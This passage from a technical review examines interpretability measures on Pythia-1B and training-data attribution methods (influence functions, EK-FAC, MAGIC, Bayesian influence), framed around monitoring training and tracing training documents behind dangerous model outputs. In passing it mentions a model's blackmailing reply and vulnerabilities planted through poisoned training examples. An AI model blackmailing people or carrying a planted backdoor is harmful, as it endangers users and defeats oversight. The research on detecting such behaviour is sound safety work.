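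In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun tested the idea on Pythia-1B, an openly released language model with a billion parameters and 154 saved checkpoints. The model has 144 components across 16 layers. Each layer contains eight attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP, which processes each position separately.

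The task was to close nested brackets of four types. A simple algorithm solves it by keeping a list of open brackets, so researchers know what the network should compute at every position. Ji and colleagues removed and replaced component outputs to identify 26 components that carry out the computation, and they used no geometric measure. In one test, they deleted the directions in which early components encode the open brackets, and accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

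### Where the parabola holds

For each component, Ji and colleagues shifted the weights by u, measured in units of the root-mean-square size of the weights in the same matrix. K(u) is the average divergence between the trained model's predictions and those of the shifted copy. Unlike the training loss, K has an exact minimum at the trained weights, and its Hessian there is the Fisher matrix F.

They then defined a region U in which the model still makes nearly the same predictions. A displacement u is in U if the divergence is at most 0.02 nats (units of natural logarithm), the loss changes by at most 0.1 nats and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. These limits must hold at u, u/2 and u/4, both on closing brackets and on all positions. No weight matrix may move by more than half its typical size.

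Take random displacements u = rz, where z is standard Gaussian and r sets the radius. Averaged over z, the odd-order terms cancel, because z and −z are equally likely:

⟨K(rz)⟩ = r²A + r⁴B + …

A is half the trace of F, meaning half the sum of its curvatures. B is the quartic coefficient, which measures how much faster (or slower, if negative) the loss rises than the parabola. For a single weight with K = ½u² + cu⁴, A is ½ and B is 3c, so the Hessian is the same for every c and only B shows the difference. Comparing two radii isolates B, since the quadratic terms cancel in

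B ≈ [⟨K(rz)⟩ − 4⟨K(rz/2)⟩] ÷ (¾r⁴)

The results below cover 33 components at all 154 checkpoints, with 256 displacements for each pair of component and checkpoint.

| Radius r | Pairs with every displacement inside U | Median gap between actual loss and parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

The gap roughly quadruples each time the radius doubles, as expected from a fourth-order term. So as long as the predictions stay nearly the same, the loss is a parabola with a small, measurable correction.

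### Counting constrained directions without sampling

On a parabola the Laplace approximation is exact, with variance 1/(tμ + γ) in a direction of curvature μ, where γ = 1/r². The average excess loss in that direction is half of μ times this variance. Multiplying by t and adding up the directions gives the learning-coefficient estimate:

λ̂ = ½ Σ tr²μᵢ / (1 + tr²μᵢ)

When tr² is small, the sum is close to tr²A, so the estimate is roughly a rescaled Fisher trace. When tr² is large, each direction with curvature well above 1/(tr²) contributes about one half, so the estimate is roughly half the number of directions that the data constrain.

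Ji and colleagues evaluated this sum for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They used stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which needs only products of F with a few vectors, so they never had to write out F, even for an MLP with 33.6 million weights. At the final checkpoint, the estimate was 87% of tr²A at tr² = 100, 28% at 10⁴ and 4% at 10⁶.

The count never levelled off. A tenfold rise in tr² multiplied it by four between 10⁵ and 10⁶, and by more than eight between 10⁷ and 10⁸, as flatter and flatter directions began to contribute. An analyst therefore cannot read off the true coefficient λ by choosing a large enough t. This fits the objection, made in the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that the theory's limiting formula can be far off for high-dimensional networks with finite data.

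To test whether sampling the real loss would have changed the count, Ji and colleagues drew weights from the Gaussian posterior and computed the correction for the difference between the real loss and its parabolic approximation. At tr² = 10⁴ and r = 0.0125, the median correction was 0.032% of the estimate, and the correction was below 0.33% in 90% of cases. The calculation assumes that the correction is small, which was doubtful for some of the MLPs, and it could miss a posterior that is far from Gaussian. The researchers also sampled the real posterior directly for seven components. At a radius of 0.05, the result stayed within 1.2% of the parabolic approximation's, although many chains failed convergence tests at the largest values of t.

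The Gaussian failed on the loss w⁴ because that loss has no curvature at its minimum. Pythia-1B has many curved directions, and the small radius stops the weights from moving far enough along the flat ones to matter. Flat directions may still determine λ in the limit, but they contribute almost nothing at the scale where the model keeps its predictions.

### How far SGLD moves the weights

Ji and colleagues also ran plain SGLD on every component and checkpoint. For an attention head, each chain made 160 updates with step size 0.000025, t = 1.77 and γ = 0.012. Over a chain, noise alone spreads each weight by √(160 × 0.000025), or about 0.063. In a sample of chains, the weights ended a median of 4.8 times their typical size from their starting values. The gradient contributed about a hundred-thousandth as much to each update as the noise did, so the chains were close to random walks. When all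 the weights of the final model moved, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 nats to 10.56, close to the 10.83 nats for guessing uniformly among the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary.

Those settings are weak, so the team repeated the test with settings from DevInterp's reference implementation (γ = 100, and t = 636 or 1,700). The weights moved by 3.0 or 6.9 times their typical size, depending on the step size. None of the 48 chains ended inside U at any combination of settings. With the smaller step size, the chain also fine-tuned the model on the small batch of bracket strings, and the loss fell below its starting value. The true learning coefficient cannot be negative, but the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions.

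A stronger pull toward the trained weights keeps the chain close to them. With γ = 1,000,000, all 48 chains ended inside U. Holding the weights within about 0.05 of their typical size takes γ ≈ 700,000, and at t = 636 a direction then needs a curvature above roughly 1,100 to have much influence on the posterior. Practically no direction has that, so the draws come from the Gaussian prior, unaffected by the loss. Their average loss is still meaningful, but it is tr²A, which the analyst could have computed directly from F. Ji and colleagues confirmed this with a more careful sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move. At r = 0.1 and t = 1,000, its estimates ranked the 144 components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (rank correlation 0.997).

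An experienced user of SGLD would have discarded most of these chains. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual practice of trying settings until the loss curve rises above its starting value and then levels off. In Ji and colleagues' main sweep, the loss was still rising during the retained draws in about 90% of cases, and the negative estimates would have been another warning. Ji and colleagues also did not try the RMSProp version that did best on deep linear networks.

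Better tuning does not remove the conflict, because part of it comes from the posterior itself. Since λ̂ is t times the average excess loss, at the common choice of t = 30 any estimate above 3 means an excess above 0.1 nats, which exceeds the limit for U. The plot of the loss can still level off at that height. A pull of γ = 300, also found in published work, lets samples spread by 1/√300 ≈ 0.058 along each flat direction, roughly two to four times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. A researcher may have good reasons to study disturbances that large, but the result then describes a network that no longer makes the trained model's predictions.

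### What the distant chains respond to

If the gap in the table kept quadrupling with each doubling of the radius, the fourth-order term would equal the quadratic term at about r = 1.3. The SGLD chains moved well beyond that radius, so the curvature at the trained weights gives little information about the losses at the points they sampled.

Ji and colleagues followed each component's SGLD estimate across training and compared it with the local quantities, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The Fisher trace had a median correlation of −0.07 with the SGLD estimate. The quartic coefficient had a correlation of 0.50 after they also adjusted for the Fisher trace.

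The quartic coefficient is a poor indicator of what a component does. It depends partly on the shape of the model's output probabilities, which is common to all components and changes as the predictions become more confident. The quartic coefficients of two components typically rise and fall together, with a median rank correlation of 0.93, but the effects of removing those components have a correlation of only 0.47. A component's quartic coefficient was also slightly negatively correlated with the effect of removing it.

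For the full model, a shared trend has a simpler explanation. If the displaced network is close to random guessing at every checkpoint, its loss is nearly constant, and the excess loss is that constant minus the trained model's loss. Across the 154 checkpoints, the full-model SGLD estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the ordinary loss, so it mostly tracked the inverted loss curve. This explanation applies mainly to early training, since the constant explained much less after step 2,000.

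*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) finds that changing only γ changes the estimate for the same trained model, and recommends holding the settings fixed in comparisons. Even with fixed settings, estimates from different points in training aren't fully comparable, because the weights grow and the same amount of noise disturbs them proportionally less.

Ji and colleagues trained a linear probe to read from the activations how far back the last unmatched opening bracket was. The probe became more accurate as the model learned, and the SGLD estimates from the distant chains followed that improvement with an adjusted correlation of 0.46, while no local measure followed it. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates reflected the feature's slow growth but were not useful for telling when it grew.

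### Agreement with ablation

Zero-ablation sets a component's output to zero and measures how much the predictions change. At the final checkpoint, the local learning-coefficient estimate and zero-ablation ranked the 144 components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (0.80 among MLPs and 0.51 among heads). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was −0.18.

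The natural sample was small, with 177 scored positions against 5,493. Ji and colleagues suggest that the correlation is low because the estimate sums curvature over all the directions in which a component's weights can move, while ablation tests a single change in the component's output. The size of the intervention does not explain the low correlation, since reducing each output by only 1% gave nearly the same value, 0.19.

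The drop from 0.64 to 0.16 depends partly on the choice of units, which is a convention. When every weight had the same absolute spread, instead of a spread proportional to its matrix's typical size, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural text. An analyst who reports such a figure should therefore report the units with it.

During training, changes in a component's Fisher trace correlated with changes in its ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. Comparing the trace with the median ablation effect of the whole model instead gave 0.50, so most of the agreement comes from a trend that all the components share. The same problem affected the distant SGLD chains. When the team swapped groups of weights between checkpoints, they found that the late rise in the trace came mainly from changes in earlier layers. Changes in the components' own weights alone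 would have lowered the trace.

Two other curvature measures were more specific. The gain Fisher is the second derivative of K as a component's output is scaled up or down, and it followed the component's own ablation effect almost perfectly (0.98 in level, 0.97 in changes). Scaling the output slightly is close to a very small ablation, so this mostly shows that small ablations predict the course of large ones in Pythia-1B. The count of constrained directions at tr² = 10⁶ also followed changes in a component's own ablation effect, at 0.40 overall but only 0.09 for the 26 components of the bracket circuit. Those components grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, which raises the curvature there without adding to the count.

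### Heads that cover for one another

Every measure of a single component, including ablation, goes wrong for the eight heads in layer 0. The contrast, which is how far the model's raw score (logit) for the correct closing bracket exceeds that for a wrong one, was about 3.5 for the intact model. At step 32,000, removing all eight heads together lowered the contrast by 2.80, while the reductions from removing each head separately added up to just 0.08. By the end of training the two figures were much closer, at 1.56 and 1.33.

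A formula with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let the output be a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. Setting either number to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. If a and b change by u and v, the squared error is u²v², which has the same form as the loss (w₁w₂)² in the two-weight example. So neither single ablations nor the Hessian reveals that the pair matters.

Across training, the sum of the eight Fisher traces followed the sum of the single ablation effects (0.71 for changes) but not the effect of removing all eight heads (0.03). Estimating one coefficient for the whole group doesn't help either. Directions that several heads share count once in the group and several times in the sum, so under a quadratic approximation the group's estimate cannot exceed the sum. At step 32,000, when the heads were compensating for one another most, Ji and colleagues obtained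 1.80 for the group and 1.84 for the sum, although removing the whole group did about 35 times as much damage as the single removals combined.

Interaction curvature, which measures how changing one component's output alters the model's response to another's, had modest success. Over 43 pairs from the circuit, it correlated with the part of the joint ablation effect that single effects don't explain, at 0.14 to 0.16 on fresh inputs, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. Checking every pair among 144 components would take 10,296 measurements. The distant SGLD estimates placed all eight heads among the top 23 components at the final checkpoint, so an analyst could at least have used them to decide where to try a joint ablation.

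### Studies in which sampling found structure

Other researchers have had better results from SGLD in language models. Baker and colleagues estimated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a 3-million-parameter model and looked for the main patterns of variation across tokens. The largest pattern was the same for all heads and accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. The second largest accounted for less than 2% and separated the heads known to form the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier, from the other heads. This separation appeared in all four training runs.

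Ji and colleagues' result does not contradict this. Both teams found one dominant trend shared by all components, but Baker and colleagues compared heads at a single checkpoint, so they could set the shared part aside and examine the remainder. They also measured covariances with individual tokens, which carry more information than one average loss per component. Their susceptibilities had very little correlation with ablation effects, which they take as a sign that the method adds something new. It could equally mean that the chains were too far from the trained weights for a fair comparison. The method also recovered a circuit that other methods had found, which is better evidence for it than the low correlation. Baker and colleagues say the effect of the SGLD settings is poorly understood.

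*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens in context with Pythia-14M and grouped them into 510 interpretable clusters. About half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate technique for decomposing activations. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used susceptibilities on a 9-billion-parameter reward model.

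*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found that SGLD estimates of the learning coefficient across the Pythia family were closely, and sometimes linearly, correlated with how far the models could be compressed. Compression methods such as rounding move the weights by a finite amount, as SGLD sampling does, so these estimates may suit that purpose better than the curvature at the trained weights. Compressibility is a property of the whole model, so it doesn't show what each component does.

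DevInterp, which Ji and colleagues cite as Snell et al., is software and has no findings of its own. Its developers warn in the documentation that "all sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters". As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a reply to the Pythia-1B results.

### What a monitor could conclude

Someone watching a training run for new capabilities could use these measures for different purposes.

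| Measure | What a change in it suggests | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | The predictions have become more or less sensitive to weight changes across the model | Which component changed; the cause may lie in earlier layers |
| Count of constrained directions | The data now constrain more of a component's weights | An existing mechanism growing stronger |
| Gain Fisher | The model relies more on this component's output | Components that cover for one another |
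| Quartic coefficient | The parabola fails sooner as the weights move away | A component's role |
| Distant SGLD estimate | A feature may be developing slowly | When it develops; changes in overall loss and weight size |
| Joint ablation | A group of components matters together | Groups that nobody thought to test |

For a known behaviour with a test set, the gain Fisher gives the best results for the compute it uses. It takes a few runs of the model per component, and in Pythia-1B it did nearly as well as ablation, so an alarm based on it could direct researchers to the right components. A low value would not justify calling a component harmless, because a behaviour can depend on a group, such as the layer-0 heads, even when no single member seems necessary. SGLD is more attractive when researchers don't yet know what to look for, since susceptibilities can reveal groupings no one specified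 in advance. It is also expensive, and Baker and colleagues paid about $5,000 to cover the attention heads of Pythia-1.4B at one checkpoint.

None of these measures has yet been tested under the conditions of monitoring during training. Ji and colleagues compared complete trajectories after training had finished, on one model and one artificial task that the model learned gradually and never mastered. An alarm would have to work from only the checkpoints so far, with a threshold chosen beforehand, and on a capability whose circuit nobody has mapped.

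## Influence functions compared with retraining

If a model gives dangerous answers, its developer will want to know which training documents caused them, and whether a model trained without those documents would be safer. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found such links in models that memorized private records or picked up a planted vulnerability from a few poisoned examples. Influence functions score each document without retraining the model.

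A rough ranking is enough for a developer who only wants a list of documents to review, since a person will check each one anyway. But a developer who plans to delete the documents and promise a safer model needs the predicted effect to match the result of retraining without them.

### Early tests

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from classical statistics to modern machine learning. In one demonstration, they trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. They deliberately left only four children in the training data, three of whom had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training data had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest.

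They also compared the scores with retraining, first on a logistic regression with 7,840 weights trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Its loss has a single minimum and curves upward in every direction. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest scores and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not fully converged and whose loss had some negative curvature. They retrained this network from its trained weights, not from scratch. With damping of 0.01, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images.

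A third model used the hinge loss, which is zero for examples the model classifies with a safe margin and rises linearly for the others. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink where these two parts meet, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to the kink. As a result, the scores greatly overestimated the effects. When Koh and Liang kept the same trained weights but computed the derivatives from a slightly smoothed version of the loss, the correlation rose to 0.95.

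In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested many more networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough for an exact Hessian. They removed flowers one at a time from the most influential sixth and retrained for 7,500 steps from the trained weights. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between estimates and retraining was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation was 0.51 even with damping. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 when they widened the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units, and also fell considerably as they added layers.

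The experiments on larger image datasets used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The table lists the networks roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
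| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The MNIST columns fit the paper's summary that influence estimates are less accurate for deeper networks and more accurate with weight decay. But on CIFAR-10, the estimates were more accurate without weight decay for two of the four networks. Each number comes from a single test image, and the choice of image matters a lot. For the small CNN with weight decay, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

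### Was the method or the test at fault?

Retraining is a noisy standard when the effect of one example is tiny. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15 between influence estimates and retraining results. They then trained the original network on all the data for two more epochs, as long as their retraining runs had lasted, and the loss on one of two test images still changed by 0.679. The retraining results therefore reflected the extra training at least as much as the missing image.

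Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repeats and statistical tests. However, they computed influence for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression on their outputs regardless of depth, so this test leaves out most of the difficulty that depth could cause. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their estimates still became much worse as the networks grew.

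Their criticism of rank correlation is more convincing. They show two sets of estimates that both score about 0.85, even though one follows the true changes up to a constant factor and the other is far from them. They also found that the test loss fluctuated during retraining on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where they computed the influence.

A control run can remove some of this noise. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) continued training twice from the same weights, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the two runs as the example's effect. This raised the correlation with the influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). So a good part of the apparent fragility came from the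 retraining test.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues also identify the sources of the remaining disagreement. They start with full retraining, which minimizes L(w) − ℓ(w)/n starting from the original random weights, where ℓ is the loss on the removed example. They then change one thing at a time until they reach the influence estimate. After each change, they measure how far the network's outputs on the training data have moved, averaged over 20 trials that each delete one random example.

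| Change | Name | Fashion-MNIST network | MNIST autoencoder | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the trained weights w₀ | Warm-start gap | 2.97 | 20.7 | 57.9 |
| Add the damping penalty (μ/2)‖w − w₀‖² | Proximity gap | 0.39 | 14.3 | 30.8 |
| Replace L with K, the divergence from the trained model's own predictions | Non-convergence gap | 0.41 | 11.4 | 61.7 |
| Replace the outputs with straight lines and K with a parabola | Linearization error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
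| Invert the curvature only approximately | Solver error | 0.01 | 0.31 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, each of the five changes contributes zero disagreement to three decimal places. For neural networks, the first three account for nearly all of the disagreement. The change from L to K matters because training usually stops while L is still decreasing, so retraining on L mixes the effect of the deletion with the effect of training for longer. K already has its minimum at w₀, so retraining on K changes the weights only if an example is removed.

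After the first three changes, the objective is

K(w) − ℓ(w)/n + (μ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

Minimizing this objective makes the model worse at the removed example while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. Bae and colleagues call the minimizing weights, as a function of how much weight the example loses, the proximal Bregman response function. The name comes from the Bregman divergence, and K is the version of that divergence for the usual classification loss. Influence functions estimate this response well. For a ResNet-20 on MNIST, their estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the proximal Bregman response, compared with 0.09 for full retraining and 0.02 for retraining from the trained weights. In the other four networks tested, the correlation with the proximal Bregman response was at least 0.93, although for one of them the rank correlation was only 0.52.

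Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the result of retraining from scratch. Those estimates may be good enough for choosing which training examples to inspect. They gave random labels to 10% of the MNIST training images they used, and found more than 80% of the mislabelled ones by inspecting the 20% of images with the highest proximal Bregman scores. But someone deciding what to filter from the next pretraining run needs to know the result of training from scratch, so for that purpose the warm-start gap is an error.

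### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have applied influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters. At that size, they usually use EK-FAC to approximate the curvature.

Take a layer that multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight matrix is then δaᵀ. The layer's block of the Fisher matrix averages products of two such gradients, so each entry involves two numbers from a and two from δ. An older method, K-FAC, treats a and δ as independent:

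⟨aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ⟩ ≈ ⟨aaᵀ⟩ ⊗ ⟨δδᵀ⟩

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two factors on the right have about 17 million each.

The eigenvectors of the two factors combine into a complete set of perpendicular directions in the layer's weight space. EK-FAC keeps those directions but corrects the curvature along each one, using the measured average squared gradient in that direction. To apply the damped inverse, the analyst rotates a gradient into these directions, divides each component by its corrected curvature plus μ, and rotates back.

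EK-FAC normally treats each layer separately, so it drops the curvature that links layers. For example, the two-weight network f(x) = abx at a = b = 1 has a curvature of 4 in one direction and 0 in the perpendicular direction. Without the Hessian entries that link the two layers, the curvature is 2 in every direction. This removes the flat direction and makes the matrix easy to invert, but the estimated effect of a document on ab is now too large by a factor of 2. With M weights in series, all equal to 1, it is too large by a factor of M. If every document's score is off by the same factor, their ranking doesn't change, but the predicted size of each effect is wrong.

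### Scoring predictions on random subsets

Researchers now mostly test such methods by removing many examples at once, which makes the effect easier to distinguish from noise. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) works as follows. Choose a quantity φ, such as the loss on one test answer. Remove a random set S of training examples, say 1% of them, retrain, and record the change in φ. The method under test predicts this change by adding up its scores for the removed examples:

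predicted change = −Σ dφ/dρᵢ, summed over the examples i in S

The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes across many random sets, usually averaged over many test answers. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0. Because the LDS uses only ranks, a method whose predictions are all a hundred times too large can still score 1.

### Differentiating through training

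The tests so far do not distinguish between two explanations for the poor estimates. Perhaps no straight line can predict the effect of removing data from a neural network, or perhaps one can, but the inverse Hessian gives it the wrong slope. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the slope exactly by differentiating through every step of training.

Consider plain gradient descent with step size η, and let r be the derivative of the current weights with respect to ρᵢ, the weight of example i. Training starts from fixed weights, so r starts at zero. Each step changes it to

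r_new = (I − ηH)r − η∇ℓᵢ

where H is the Hessian of the current batch's loss, and the last term appears only if the batch contains example i. No inverse appears anywhere. If a direction has constant curvature κ and the example has constant slope g there, then after T full-batch steps

r = −g [1 − (1 − ηκ)^T] / κ

With positive curvature and small steps, the bracket approaches 1 as training goes on, so r approaches −g/κ, the influence function. In a flat direction, r is −ηTg, which is large but finite because training time is finite. Training time therefore limits r as damping does in the usual formula. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions that do not include a convex loss, influence functions approximate this exact derivative after long enough training.

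MAGIC runs the calculation backward from φ, which gives the scores of all training examples in one pass. A pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Because differentiation is linear, a weighted sum over many prompts counts as one φ, so a developer could average over all the prompts that elicit a behaviour. φ must be differentiable, so it could be the log-probability of the blackmailing reply but not how often the model blackmails. Chen and colleagues use the same linearity to approximate the scores for many separate queries from a smaller number of passes.

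To make the derivative well defined, Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the initial weights and the order of the data in the original run and every retraining. They compared MAGIC with two existing methods, EK-FAC and TRAK (which compresses gradients at random). With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instruction data, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, while the existing methods were off by orders of magnitude.

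The linear approximation is accurate for small random removals, at least in these training runs, but the older methods estimate its slope poorly. The comparison overstates how bad those methods are. Each run differs from the average over all data orders, so even a method that predicted the average effect perfectly would score below 1 here. EK-FAC scores contain no information about the particular order used, so part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 comes from testing them against one specific run.

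MAGIC also needs smooth training, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the influence of the earliest data.

### Full pretraining runs and new seeds

The Gemma test covered fine-tuning, but the stories about evil AIs are in the pretraining data. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on an even mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. They followed models with 86 million and 152 million parameters as they learned to solve two-step problems of a kind missing from the training data.

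The calculation failed for the full run of the smaller model. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step back through training, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over 30,518 steps. Ordinary 32-bit numbers can't go much above 10³⁸, and 45% of the scores overflowed. In the formula for r, such growth occurs when κ is negative, because 1 − ηκ is then greater than 1. More precise arithmetic would not make the prediction accurate, since no realistic loss changes by anything like 10⁵⁰ when a document's weight goes from 1 to 0. Lee and colleagues kept the scores finite by limiting the derivative's size during the backward pass, but the LDS was then 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With 12 retrainings each, neither differs reliably from zero.

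Results were much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, from before it could solve any of the problems to when it solved most of them, and analysed the next 100 steps from each. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three. A dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retrainings. In the smaller model, one window of 400 steps scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so its length may not be the only cause. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) studies approximate methods that also follow the training path but need less computation, and it identifies the learning rate and path length as the two factors that govern one main type of error.

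Even accurate influence scores describe only one training run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under different seeds, batch sizes and optimizers, and the rank correlations between runs were at most 0.09. The blocks that mattered in one run mostly didn't matter in another. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over seeds to get scores for the training procedure as a whole. If the correlation between runs is 0.05, the average would need to include about 19 runs for the part they share to make up half its variance.

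An average can also obscure changes that matter for safety. If removing a document makes a dangerous behaviour appear in one training run out of twenty, the mean hardly changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose predicting the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. They train several models, use the exact derivative to estimate where each would have ended up without the example, and compare these estimates with the original models. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another barely changed the average but made the predictions far more uncertain. Their retraining demonstrations use small networks and datasets, such as MNIST.

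### Removing related documents

A developer who filters training data removes documents because they have something in common, but the linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random sets, which are an easier test of influence functions.

A linear approximation may work for removing a random 1% of the data but fail for removing 1% by topic, partly because the positive and negative scores of random documents mostly cancel. Chen and colleagues observe that the scores for a given query average out to nearly zero. If scores have typical size s, the sum for 500 random documents is typically about 22s, while the sum for 500 documents that all push the model the same way is about 500s. Removing documents by topic can therefore move the model some 20 times as far as removing the same number at random, which may be too far for the approximation to hold.

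The other reason is that the removed documents also contribute curvature. Suppose every loss is exactly quadratic, and let g_S and H_S be the summed gradient and summed Hessian of the removed group. The true shift in the weights is (nH − H_S)⁻¹g_S, but adding up influence scores gives (nH)⁻¹g_S. In a direction where the group supplies a share α of the curvature, the estimate equals the true shift times 1 − α. A random 1% of the data supplies about 1% of the curvature in every direction, so the estimate is about 1% too small. If the group supplies 90% of the curvature in a direction that affects some behaviour, the true shift in that direction is ten times the estimate. The documents about AI that Tice and colleagues removed were 9% of the data, but they may have supplied a much larger share of the curvature that matters for a model's predictions about how AIs behave.

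First-order estimates become inaccurate once enough training data is removed, even at random. Bae and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the training data and found that the linearization error, negligible for single examples, rose sharply. MAGIC's scores also fall as the removed share grows to 20%, and because its slope is exact, the drop comes from the linear approximation itself.

Lee and colleagues came closest to the case a safety team would face, because they deleted whole categories of training data. They started from a checkpoint where the larger model solved 17 of 200 test problems and continued training for eight passes over the remaining data. The model solved 148 problems when they removed a random eighth of the data. When they removed the same amount from a single category instead, it solved 144 without verbal explanations, 139 without code, 126 without simple arithmetic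 facts and 0 without worked examples.

The scores from the 100-step windows would not have predicted the damage from deleting worked examples. Worked examples had many of the most helpful scores and many of the most harmful ones, and their average was close to zero, so the total would have suggested that deleting them made little difference. The mismatch has causes besides nonlinearity, since the deletion runs lasted much longer than the windows and the worked examples had the same format as the test problems. A category's share of the extreme scores was more informative than its total. This share was stable across seeds and put the four arithmetic categories in the same order as the damage from deleting them, although four items would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24.

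## Influence estimated by sampling the weights

The Bayesian influence function measures a training document's influence on an answer by the covariance of their losses over sampled weights. A developer can use it to look for the documents behind a dangerous answer without inverting a Hessian. Kreer and colleagues built a version for single checkpoints and compared it with EK-FAC. In their tests, sampling predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC on images and worse on text, although it should do better if flat directions in the loss make the inverse Hessian unreliable.

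### What sampling adds to the formula

Let φ be the loss on the answer, and let Σ = (tH + γI)⁻¹ be the covariance of the weights under the Laplace approximation. Expanding both losses around the trained weights gives

Cov[φ, ℓᵢ] = ∇φᵀ Σ ∇ℓᵢ + ½ tr(∇²φ Σ ∇²ℓᵢ Σ) + …

The influence is −β times this covariance. Because Σ is the damped inverse Hessian divided by t, the first term becomes the influence function with damping γ/t. The trace term remains even if every loss is exactly quadratic. Upweighting an example whose loss is sharply curved narrows the posterior, which lowers the average of any φ that curves upward. The remaining terms come from third and higher derivatives. In practice, a gap between the two methods also includes sampling error and EK-FAC's error in approximating the curvature.

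The later terms shrink faster than the leading one as γ grows. If γ/t is also much larger than the curvatures, the whole score approaches a constant multiple of GradSim, the plain dot product of two gradients. Kreer and colleagues' settings imply the following values.

| Experiment | t | γ | Equivalent damping γ/t | Spread of a weight along a flat direction, 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, images | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
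| ResNet-9, retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-14M, retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 63 | 0.004 |
| Pythia models, timing | 30 | 300 | 10 | 0.058 |

### Retraining tests

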